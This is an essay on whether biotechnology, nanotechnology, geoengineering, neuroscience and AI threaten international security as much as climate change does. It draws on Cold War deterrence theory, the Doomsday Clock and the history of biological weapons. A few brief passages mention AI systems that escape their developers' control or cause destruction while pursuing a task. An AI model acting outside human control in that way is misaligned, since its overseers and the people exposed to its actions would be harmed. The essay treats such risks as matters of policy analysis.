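# Emerging technologies as a threat to international security: is the danger comparable to climate change?

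## What is the claim, and who has made it?

Emerging technologies are those whose main uses are still being developed, so their effects are uncertain. Since the early 2000s, scientists and policy writers have argued that some of them could turn states against one another, or kill people on a scale usually associated with nuclear war or the worst outcomes of climate change. Their warnings focus on five fields.

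Biotechnology alters living things or makes new ones. Synthetic biology, its most ambitious branch, aims to design biological systems from scratch, which could produce new medicines and also new diseases. Nanotechnology works with matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Security worries about it have mostly concerned molecular manufacturing, a proposed way to build products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the earth's climate. Its most disputed form, solar geoengineering, would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Neuroscience is relevant because it can produce drugs and devices that read or change brain activity. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the engineering of machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought.

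All five are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. A technology is destabilising if it makes war, an arms race or a dangerous act by one party more likely. A global catastrophe is an event that kills many millions of people or does comparable damage worldwide. Climate change is usually described in security debates as a threat multiplier, which means that it worsens existing causes of conflict but does not start wars by itself. For example, a drought can worsen a dispute over a river.

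### Two routes to harm, three strengths of claim

A technology can threaten international security by directly killing large numbers of people, as an engineered pandemic would, whoever released it and whether or not they meant to. It can also damage relations between states before it has hurt anybody. Rivals may race to acquire it, a government may attack early because it fears what a neighbour will soon be able to do, or one country may use it alone, with consequences for the others. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these two routes, although evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a laboratory accident could kill millions without making any state more hostile, while an arms race could end in war even if the weapon never works.

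The comparison with climate change also varies in strength. The mildest version is that emerging technologies, like climate change, are dangers that no country can handle alone. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Bess (2022) groups fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI together because each is powerful, hard to control and the object of a race between nations. But Bess rates their worst cases differently, on a five-step scale from the loss of a city to the destruction of all life on the planet. Bess thinks that synthetic biology and AI would probably stop at the fourth step, human extinction, while nuclear war or severe climate change could go further and leave the earth uninhabitable for most forms of life.

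The strongest form of the claim is that emerging technologies are more dangerous than climate change. The cosmologist Martin Rees defended this view in *We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks* (Rees, 2013). After mentioning the political tensions that scarcity and a changing climate might bring, he called the downsides of cyber-, bio- and nanotechnology "even more worrying". He argued that a few people could set off a breakdown too sudden for governments to contain, and that societies have survived storms and plagues for millennia but have lived with these newer hazards for only a short time. This inexperience is a good reason to be unsure how large the danger is, but it does not by itself make the danger larger than that of climate change, about which scientists know much more.

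The view that the technologies are about as dangerous as climate change lies between the two, and none of the writers discussed below states it explicitly. One can construct it by combining a 2007 judgement that climate change is nearly as dire as nuclear weapons with a 2014 judgement that new technologies may match or exceed nuclear weapons. But different people made these judgements, and they did not use a common scale.

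### From von Neumann to Rees

The argument is older than most of the technologies. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose computer had helped American physicists build the hydrogen bomb, made it in *Fortune* magazine in *Can we survive technology* (von Neumann, 1955). He argued that industrial progress had always widened the area over which people acted, and that states had coped by expanding their territory and joining into larger political units. By the 1950s, he thought, they were running out of room on the planet. New techniques affected the whole earth, but each government controlled only part of it. In the nuclear field, even a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure.

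His most developed example was the climate. Von Neumann noted that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that volcanic dust was known to cool it by reflecting sunlight. He thought deliberate control of the climate was technically possible, for an investment like the one that had built the railways, and expected it within a few decades. He thought the same knowledge would lend itself to "forms of climatic warfare as yet unimagined". American research on altering the weather was under way at the time, much of it secret, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Modification Schemes*.

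Later writers adopted, knowingly or not, his general point that the danger lies in usefulness itself. The more a technique can do, the more "unstabilizing" (his word) it may be. A 2017 survey fits this rather well. The World Economic Forum's *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017) reports that experts who assessed twelve emerging technologies for the Forum's annual risk report ranked AI and robotics first for both potential benefits and potential harm. These rankings are expert opinion about the future, not a measurement of harm.

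Von Neumann did not believe bans would work, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate for long. He thought even military secrecy would last only perhaps five years. He argued that a ban would have to be worldwide, since a state that cheated would gain an advantage, and that an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only once countries had settled their disputes. He preferred abolishing war but doubted it would happen, so he recommended patience and day-to-day judgement. He also warned that most first guesses about how technology will change politics are wrong, as his own timetable for climate control turned out to be.

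Forty-five years later Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reached the opposite conclusion about bans. His *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) singled out genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to be large. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so individuals or small groups could do what had once taken a state. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". It would be worse than a bomb in one respect, because an engineered organism or a self-copying machine multiplies, while a bomb explodes only once. Private companies, rather than government laboratories, were also doing most of the development, for profit.

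Besides direct harm from the three technologies, Joy feared an arms race over them, which he called "perhaps the greatest risk" because such races are very hard to stop once they have begun. He rejected defensive shields as either unachievable or as dangerous as what they would guard against. That left relinquishment, his term for giving up certain lines of research altogether. He cited as precedents the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

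Joy conceded that the commercial and military uses of his three technologies are hard to separate, and that checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale. This is close to von Neumann's objection. The precedent does not really answer it, because a government can renounce a weapon and keep its pharmaceutical industry, while giving up the research behind both would be a much greater sacrifice.

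Rees (2003) took the worry about small groups furthest. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article that accompanied his book *Our Final Century*, he imagined a world in which millions of ordinary citizens have the destructive capacity once held by the leaders of the superpowers, so that one person's irrationality or mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. He doubted that matters would get that far. Long before then, he thought, many people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks. A loner with the outlook of someone who writes computer viruses could do it without an organised network. Societies that knew they could not prevent the next attack might decay under the strain.

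The book became known for one sentence, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *End of the world?*, in which Rees gave present civilisation odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of lasting to the end of the century. Reviewers were doubtful. The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* treated the figure as eye-catching guesswork, and the former diplomat Crispin Tickell, in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, professed more faith in human ingenuity and good sense. The figure is also easy to misuse, because it covers environmental disasters and hazards from space as well as new technology, and concerns the survival of a civilisation, which could fail while the species lived on. It includes no separate estimate for biotechnology or AI that could be compared with one for climate change.

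### The Doomsday Clock in 2007

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. Since 1947 the magazine has published the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The closer the hands are to midnight, the more danger the magazine's experts think the world is in. For sixty years the Clock reflected only nuclear danger. In January 2007 the Bulletin's directors moved the hands from seven minutes to midnight to five, and for the first time they gave climate change as one of the reasons. In the Bulletin's *5 minutes to midnight* (2007), they judged its dangers "nearly as dire" as those of nuclear weapons. They expected it to do most of its harm to the places and farmland people depend on, but added that it was likely to contribute to mass migration and even to wars over land and water, which treats climate change as a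 threat multiplier.

Brumfiel (2007), in *Doomsday draws two minutes closer*, reported for *Nature* that the group had considered several threats, including nanotechnology and bioterrorism, before it settled on climate change as the threat to add. Although this is the best-known attempt to rank such dangers together, the directors did not explain in their statement why they had passed over the others.

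Rachel Bronson, a later president of the Bulletin, described the decision in a 2023 essay for the Kroc Institute as one of the organisation's most controversial. She acknowledged the obvious objection from critics that nuclear war could destroy civilisation in minutes, while climate change takes decades. She replied that climate change comes in degrees, and that rising seas are already destroying some low-lying communities in the Solomon Islands. She also defended the pairing on the ground that both problems demand a global response, though one can accept that argument without thinking the two dangers equally large. The decision also turned the Clock from a gauge of nuclear danger into a gauge of the damage that people might do to themselves with their inventions, and under that definition there was no principled reason to include only two dangers.

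### The Oxford brief of 2014

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) is the fullest short statement of the case. It is a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research group that studied large-scale questions about humanity's future. Seven researchers signed it, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They begin with nuclear weapons. The first atomic bombs were a thousand times more powerful than earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more powerful again. The bombing of Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt. A technology can therefore create an entirely new kind of danger before politicians have time to think about it.

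The seven then name four technologies that might do so again.

- Synthetic biology could let people design pathogens that escape the limits which natural selection places on natural diseases.
- Geoengineering with sulphate particles was, they thought, already within technical reach. A single country might use it to protect itself from warming, at the risk of drought, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer elsewhere.
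- Distributed manufacturing, which means making goods without centralised factories, had already produced home-made guns from 3D printers. Its extreme form would be a small nanotechnological fabricator in the home, which would make arms control far harder. The first country to master the technology might also produce new weapons in bulk and start an arms race.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and plan across every domain that humans can, might give one state or group a decisive advantage over all others, or cause great destruction by accident while carrying out a task.

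The seven argue that these technologies would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce and which governments can guard. The new technologies, once they existed, would have no comparable bottleneck, and small countries or even terrorist groups could get hold of them. This argument fits synthetic biology much better than it fits AI. With AI, the seven worry that one party will get far ahead of everyone else, but a technology can't be within everyone's reach while only one government has it. It might go from one situation to the other, but the brief doesn't explain how or when. The two fears also call for different policies, since measures that stop a technology from spreading tend to leave it under the control of a few.

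The rest of the argument explains why so little had been done. Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good. Because everyone benefits no matter who pays, a country that spends money on it gets only a small share of the return, and markets supply too little. Governments would have to cooperate, and sometimes a single refusal could ruin the effort. Disasters tend to attract attention after they happen, but the first one here might leave nobody able to learn from it. Regulation would impose costs on a few industries and regulators while spreading its benefits thinly and invisibly over everybody else, so most of the lobbying would come from one side. Future generations, who have most to gain, cannot vote, and politicians facing the next election have little reason to speak for them. Since progress might come suddenly, the seven conclude that governments should act before any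 breakthrough looks imminent. Among other things, they propose an independent review modelled on the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. They also try to calculate what protection would be worth, using a 2008 survey of people at an Oxford conference on global risks. The participants, who were hardly a neutral sample, put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above ten per cent.

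Two of the brief's seven signatories were more guarded when they wrote for the British government's chief scientific adviser in the same year. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) described the scenarios as extreme events with low probability and high impact, and their opening list no longer included distributed manufacturing. They stated that natural pandemics posed a greater threat at the time than engineered ones. They also drew on a 2012 survey of AI researchers, but warned that only 29 of the 100 people approached had answered and that it would be a mistake to take the probabilities at face value. The brief reports similar survey figures without such a warning.

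Neuroscience is missing from the brief and from the earlier list in Wilson (2012), which grouped bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering. No single person seems to have added it. In 2003 Rees predicted that medication and chip implants would modify people's minds and personalities by the middle of the century, but he did not present this as a cause of war. *Five Emerging Technologies to Act On Now* (Graabak, Koomen and Reddel, 2024) covers neurotechnology alongside biotechnology, climate intervention and AI, with quantum technology in place of the nanotechnology on earlier lists. On neurotechnology, Graabak, Koomen and Reddel worry mainly about surveillance, manipulation and freedom of thought. They mention military uses briefly, in connection with devices that would help soldiers choose targets. The set of five fields is therefore a composite, and neuroscience joined it largely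 because of concerns about relations between citizens and their own governments rather than between states.

### The Clock in 2026

On 27 January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest it has ever been. Its statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), treats biological threats and AI alongside nuclear weapons and climate change, so the kind of danger that the directors passed over in 2007 is now an established part of its assessment.

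The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) sets out the biological part of the claim, which has four elements. The first is mirror life, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. In late 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned that such cells might evade both predators and immune systems, spread through most ecosystems and threaten all life on earth. If they are right, Bess's ceiling for synthetic biology was too low. The second element is the use of AI tools to design new biological threats. The other two are state weapons programmes in a period of weakening international norms, and the decline of public health services in the United States. These are political developments rather than emerging technologies, but they would make any outbreak, natural or engineered, more dangerous.

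The experts who set the Clock worry less about AI causing mass death than about how it affects the way states behave. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) warns of military commanders coming to depend on systems whose workings they cannot inspect, especially in decisions about nuclear weapons. It also says that AI-made disinformation makes it harder to deal with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so AI is itself something like a threat multiplier. Neither the main statement nor either of these longer texts mentions nanotechnology, neuroscience or geoengineering.

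The Clock supports only the mildest form of the claim. It is a panel's collective judgement and combines every danger in a single setting, so nobody can tell how much of the 85 seconds is due to AI and how much to carbon dioxide. Much of the movement in 2026 clearly came from nuclear politics. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) highlighted the approaching end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals. Even under disruptive technologies, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists discusses Golden Dome, the planned American shield against ballistic missiles. The objection to it, that a partly effective defence provokes the other side into building more missiles, dates from the Reagan years.

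## How does it differ from Cold War thinking about defence?

The word "destabilising" acquired its technical meaning between the late 1950s and the 1970s, when a small group of American strategists tried to work out how two states that could destroy each other might avoid doing so. They were less concerned with a weapon's power than with whether it would give a frightened government a reason to attack. Anyone who calls AI or geoengineering destabilising today is borrowing from a theory about two superpowers armed with missiles and bombers.

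### Deterrence and the advantage of striking first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that it depends on the force that would survive a surprise attack, because a bomber destroyed on the ground cannot retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He was disagreeing with the many politicians and commentators of the 1950s who thought that nuclear weapons had made deterrence automatic, because a handful of hydrogen bombs could do more damage than any aggressor would accept. One journalist had suggested that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the Americans kept each bomber at a separate base, in a shelter strong enough to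 stand at the edge of a bomb crater, its chance of surviving would be about one in a million.

He then imagined the worst case, in which each superpower could destroy the other's nuclear forces by shooting first. He compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where whoever waited would probably die, so neither could risk waiting, even if both would rather have walked away. If both sides' weapons could survive an attack, neither would gain by going first, and both could take the time to check whether an alarm was real.

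The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), an essay first published in 1960, that an advantage in striking first makes war more likely even when both sides have it, because each must worry that the other is about to use it. By that test, even a missile that could destroy a city might be desirable if it couldn't hit other missiles, because it would be useless for a surprise attack on the enemy's forces. Schelling compared this arrangement, in which each side could destroy the other's cities, to an exchange of hostages. He also thought that governments which thoroughly distrusted each other could still cooperate to reduce the temptation to strike first, and that this might sometimes require more weapons instead of fewer. Strategists came to call this goal strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking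 first or by racing to build more weapons.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) connected all this with a much older problem, the security dilemma. One state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in turn, even if nobody wants a war. Before 1914, Britain had a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, British ministers saw only a threat of invasion.

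The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given current technology. Jervis divided this into two questions. The first is whether a defender must spend more than a dollar to offset each dollar an attacker spends. If so, an arms race is likely. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait. If it is better to strike, a crisis can easily become a war. In 1914 European governments believed that the attacker had the advantage and hurried to move first, but trenches and machine guns soon turned out to favour the defender. A mistaken belief about a technology can therefore be as dangerous as the technology itself. This is a particular problem with emerging technologies, because nobody yet knows what they will do.

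### Ten missiles against ten

Suppose two rivals each have ten missiles in underground silos. Each missile carries one warhead, which has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one government fires all ten at its enemy's silos, it destroys eight warheads on average, leaving its enemy with two and itself with none.

Now suppose every missile carries ten warheads that can each go to a different target, called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). Each side has 100 warheads but still only ten silos. The attacker needs to fire only one missile, with one warhead for each enemy silo, and again destroys eight silos on average, which now contain eighty warheads.

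| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on each side at the start | 10 | 100 |
| Warheads the attacker uses | 10 | 10 |
| Warheads the victim loses, on average | 8 | 80 |
| Warheads left to the attacker | 0 | 90 |
| Warheads left to the victim, on average | 2 | 20 |

A second missile aimed at the same ten silos would cut each silo's chance of surviving to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If the hits are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that the victim has no missiles left, while the attacker still has eighty warheads.

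The potential victim can make the same calculation. A government with all its warheads in ten silos expects to lose most of them if it waits, and it knows that its rival faces the same prospect. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) describes the resulting urge as "use them or lose them". Launching at the first warning would keep the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

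Disarmament can backfire because the success of a surprise attack depends on the ratio of warheads to targets. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates this with missiles that each carry one warhead and have a 50 per cent chance of destroying their target. Schelling supposes that a country must have 100 missiles left after an attack for its threat of retaliation to be an effective deterrent. If it starts with 200, an attacker has to fire just over 200 to bring it below that level. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Large arsenals are therefore safer than small ones when both sides are equally armed, and a treaty that cut each side from 800 missiles to 200 would make a successful surprise attack much easier.

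MIRVs reversed this, because they increased the number of warheads but not the number of targets. Arms control helped to bring them about, because the superpowers' talks in the late 1960s aimed to limit missiles and bombers, not warheads. According to *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the natural response was to get as much as possible out of each missile.

Potter (1977) criticised arguments from exchange ratios, like the one in this example, for ignoring the difference between missiles in silos and missiles on submarines, and the make-up of each side's forces as a whole. If each country also had fifty warheads at sea, where nobody could find them, an attack that destroyed every silo would still bring catastrophic retaliation. Even without submarines, the twenty warheads that survive the first strike could destroy twenty cities. Striking first is an advantage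 only compared with being struck first, and mainly for countries that keep most of their weapons in a few vulnerable places.

### Why a shield could count as an offensive weapon

"In the context of deterrence, offensive weapons are those that provide defense," Jervis wrote. Suppose the country with 90 warheads left in the example also has a missile defence that can stop 15. The defence would be nearly useless against a full attack by 100 warheads, but it would let through only 5 of the 20 that survive a first strike. A modest defence therefore helps a government that shoots first much more than one that waits. Rivals will notice this whatever the owner intends. They may add warheads to overwhelm the defence, which starts an arms race, or plan to fire earlier, which makes every crisis more dangerous. For the same reason, some arms controllers opposed defences around cities but liked defences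 around missile fields, which protect only the ability to retaliate.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted such defences. Wohlstetter's earlier view had been more mixed. He agreed that a leakproof defence would make deterrence impossible, but added that deterrence would hardly matter if both sides had one. He thought such a defence was out of reach. Even so, he wanted some protection for cities, which might leave 120 million survivors instead of 50 million if a war began by accident. This is a serious argument for missile defence, and the theory of stability does not refute it, because a shield could make war somewhat more likely and still save tens of millions of lives if war came. Nobody knows how much more likely it would make war, so a government cannot weigh that risk against the lives saved.

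### Five assumptions

Cold War strategists assumed that only a few rival states would have the most dangerous weapons, that the materials for them were scarce, and that a victim would know who had attacked. They also assumed that governments would develop the weapons in military programmes, and that the way to answer a threat was to use or threaten armed force. These assumptions were roughly true of nuclear missiles but are less true of the five emerging technologies, though how much less varies a good deal between them.

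Biotechnology is the main challenge to the idea that only a few states matter, since its skills and equipment could spread to small laboratories or terrorist groups. Molecular manufacturing would be another if anyone ever built the home fabricator that its early critics feared. AI is a mixed case, because millions of people can use it but only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most capable systems. Solar geoengineering and military neuroscience still seem to require a state's resources, although dozens of countries might be able to attempt geoengineering, and bargaining among dozens is harder than between two. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, add that private companies can also do damage, even without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally caused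 what they call the largest IT outage in history, at a cost of more than $5.4 billion to the biggest American companies.

None of the five fields depends on a scarce raw material as a nuclear bomb does, though AI and solar geoengineering have other bottlenecks. Microbes reproduce, drugs and devices that act on the brain need no rare ingredient, and molecular manufacturing would use common elements. Anyone who has a finished AI model can copy it for almost nothing, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so for now AI has a bottleneck rather like enriched uranium. For solar geoengineering, the sulphur for reflective particles is cheap, but a fleet of aircraft that can carry it into the upper atmosphere is expensive.

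Cold War deterrence assumed that a country could identify its attacker, as the victim of a ballistic missile usually can. With an epidemic, investigators might argue for years over whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate, and a government cannot credibly threaten retaliation against an attacker it cannot identify. AI-assisted attacks on computer networks raise the same difficulty in a milder form, as would drugs or devices used covertly on another country's officials. Solar geoengineering hardly raises this problem, because other governments could see the flights and measure the particles, although they could not easily prove that the programme had caused a particular drought. Weapons from a molecular factory would probably be as easy to trace as other weapons, depending on what they were.

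None of the five fields is mainly a military programme. Arms-control inspectors could count missile silos because silos had no civilian use. They would find it much harder to identify threats among AI companies, pharmaceutical laboratories and makers of brain implants, some of which already treat people with epilepsy. Most work on nanotechnology and solar geoengineering is civilian too. The difference from the Cold War is one of degree, however, since the purpose of a technology could be unclear even in 1960. Schelling noted that a reconnaissance satellite might warn of an attack or find targets for one, and he expected experts to change their minds about such things from one year to the next.

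Biotechnology departs furthest from Cold War thinking about defence, because armed force is of no use against a virus that escaped by mistake. Vaccines and disease surveillance would protect people better than missiles. Bombing an airfield might interrupt a geoengineering programme, but it would not settle what temperature the planet should be. Governments can try to deter one another from using AI weapons, but they cannot deter an accident with an AI system that its own developers fail to control. A drug that kept soldiers awake, or a factory that produced weapons faster, would fit Cold War thinking fairly easily.

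So only biotechnology breaks all five assumptions. A dispute over solar geoengineering would probably be a traditional, open one between governments, although the technology is not a weapon.

### Security without an enemy

The meaning of "security" was also changing. For most of the Cold War, national security meant defending the state against other states' armed forces. In a 1983 article, *Redefining Security*, the political scientist Richard Ullman argued that this purely military definition led governments to neglect dangers that might do more harm. He defined a threat to national security as any event or course of action that could drastically and quite quickly lower the quality of life of a country's people, or seriously narrow the choices open to its government or its private citizens and organisations. This definition included epidemics and earthquakes. In 1994 the United Nations Development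 Programme went further and promoted "human security", which put people's safety ahead of that of states and included protection from hunger, disease and repression.

Rickli and Vllasi describe a later shift, from threats to risks. To assess a threat, an analyst asks what an opponent can do and what it intends. A risk can exist without an opponent, and its severity depends on how many people it would affect, how badly, and how probable it is. They borrow the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of "manufactured risks", which people create through their own technology and which cross borders. The appropriate response to these is often resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning, whereas Cold War strategists would have looked to retaliation. Rickli and Vllasi also dislike definitions of catastrophe that depend on a number of deaths. They ask whether an event that kills 99 million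 people would fail to count if the threshold were 100 million. They would instead consider whether the event knocks out the functions that a society needs to survive.

The comparison with climate change would make little sense without this wider definition. Cold War thinking required a threat to involve intent, so a warming climate could at most make a real threat worse. Under the wider definition, it can count as a threat itself, alongside an engineered virus or a runaway AI system.

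The wider definition also has drawbacks. Stephen Walt, another political scientist, objected in 1991 that a concept of security that included pollution, disease and recessions would lose its coherence. Rickli and Vllasi lend some support to his objection when they class a global financial crisis as a possible catastrophic risk. Their measure of severity is also hard to apply, because it includes probability, and nobody has a reliable probability for most of the dangers discussed here. People can also call something a security threat to make exceptional measures seem justified, a process scholars call securitisation. States also still pose threats. Much of Rickli and Vllasi's own evidence concerns NATO's rivalry with hostile governments over cyberattacks, drones and propaganda, and they acknowledge that conventional military threats have re-emerged since the war in Ukraine.

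### The Cold War was less tidy than its theory

The contrast is easy to exaggerate. The Soviet Union ran a large and secret biological weapons programme, and governments took environmental warfare seriously enough to agree a treaty against it in 1977. Accidents also worried strategists from the start. Wohlstetter mentioned two involving B-47 bombers in 1958, in Morocco and South Carolina, and a recent explosion of Nike air-defence missiles, and he expected more. He saw that precautions against a surprise attack, such as keeping more bombers on alert, would make accidents more likely. One remedy was the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on a warning would turn back unless they received a specific order to go on, so a crew whose radio failed would return home rather than start a war. Schelling (1960) complained that analysts had written less explicitly than novelists about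 how an accidental war might begin.

Cold War strategists feared accidents that a government would mistake for an attack, or failures of control that would set off a real one. Most of the deaths would have come from the nuclear exchange that followed. A pathogen that leaks from a laboratory can kill people even if no government mistakes the leak for an attack.

Cold War strategists did not have a single doctrine, either. Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that they never agreed on a definition of strategic stability, and that Schelling gave advice that seems to contradict the idea. In July 1961, during the crisis over West Berlin, President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on how the United States might use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out. Schelling recommended choosing targets for the message they would convey to Soviet leaders, and treated the military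 damage as incidental. The defence official Paul Nitze saw that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would reply with twelve, and eventually one side would decide to seek the advantages of a first strike.

Gavin traces the contradiction to American foreign policy. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to feel safe from a surprise attack, but it also wanted Soviet leaders to fear that a quarrel over Berlin might escalate out of control, because it could not defend the city with conventional forces. Gavin notes that analysts increasingly apply the standard of stability to AI and cyber weapons. That standard was never quite settled even for nuclear weapons, whose physical effects strategists understood far better.

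### Golden Dome

Cold War reasoning about defence is still in daily use, and Golden Dome is the clearest example. The plan, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, would use interceptors on land, at sea and in space to protect the United States from missiles launched by any adversary, including Russia and China. The objection that such shields fuel an arms race already lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

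*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) restates the Cold War argument against missile defence with few changes. Lamb and Grego see no prospect of an effective defence against long-range missiles, but think that trying to build one is dangerous because rivals will respond to what it might one day be able to do. The easiest response is to add warheads. The New START limits lapsed in February 2026, and Lamb and Grego think Russia could quickly put more warheads on its existing missiles. That would bring back the arithmetic of the ten-warhead missile. They are especially worried about interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch, which they expect to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes.

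They cite Vladimir Putin's 2018 announcement of new ways to deliver nuclear weapons as evidence that shields provoke new weapons. Putin presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since a leader who wanted the weapons anyway would have said the same.

The cost of Golden Dome bears on Jervis's question about money. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that one illustrative version of the system would cost $1.2 trillion. Hussein (2026) compares this with the $175 billion that Trump first mentioned. About $730 billion would go on space-based interceptors, enough to destroy only about ten incoming missiles, according to Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026). An attacker could offset those interceptors by firing ten more missiles,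 at a tiny fraction of the price.

Russia and China use the same theory. In a joint statement of May 2025, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they called the plan "deeply destabilizing" and accused Washington of denying the link between offensive and defensive arms. Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* that they also alleged the United States was deliberately acquiring the means for a first strike. Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over ‘Golden Dome’ plans* (2026) reports that they complained again a year later and also criticised Washington for not working on a replacement for the lapsed treaty. Neither government is a neutral judge, and Air University (2025), the US Air Force's centre for professional education, observed that the 2025 statement left out their own work on space-based systems.

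Parts of Golden Dome, especially the space-based interceptors, would be new technology. But the dispute is about a few states, their military programmes and the fear of a surprise attack, the same concerns Wohlstetter wrote about during the Cold War.

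## Could biotechnology upset international security?

Cold War thinking about defence applies poorly to biotechnology, although the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history during the Cold War. Plenty of historical evidence shows that such weapons make governments fear one another. The best evidence that a disease could kill on a catastrophic scale comes from pandemics that nobody is known to have started deliberately.

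### What has become easier

Biologists can now order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which builds the molecule from chemicals and posts it to them. The price has fallen from several dollars per letter of the sequence around 2000 to less than ten cents. Changing the DNA of living cells has become cheaper too, especially since 2012, when researchers showed how to use a bacterial defence system called CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen point. In 2002 a team led by the virologist Eckard Wimmer made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and mail-order DNA. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox that had apparently died out in nature. Both teams consisted of experienced virologists.

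Knowledge is harder to contain than DNA. To make a vaccine, scientists need to know what lets a virus infect people and spread between them, and someone who wanted to make a disease worse would need the same knowledge. Once a journal has published such a finding, nobody can take it back. Companies that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders, which is the nearest biological equivalent to guarding uranium, and many of them screen their orders, mostly voluntarily.

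Covid-19 gives an idea of how much harm a pandemic can do. The World Health Organization estimated that it caused about 14.9 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, including deaths from other causes when hospitals were full. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected it to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024. The virus killed at most about one in a hundred of the people it infected. A deadlier virus that spread equally well would do more harm, though nobody has shown that they could design one.

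### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and nearly every country has joined. It permits work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, and there would be few vaccines without such work. Whether a laboratory complies can therefore depend on what its staff intend. The convention has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

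The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, some in military laboratories and others in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. The cause was not settled until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the outbreak had a military origin. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989.

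Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had given up the American programme in 1969. The assumption was convenient for people whose careers depended on the weapons, and Alibek abandoned it only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. If his account is right, this was a severe case of the security dilemma, because neither a public renunciation nor a treaty had reassured the other side.

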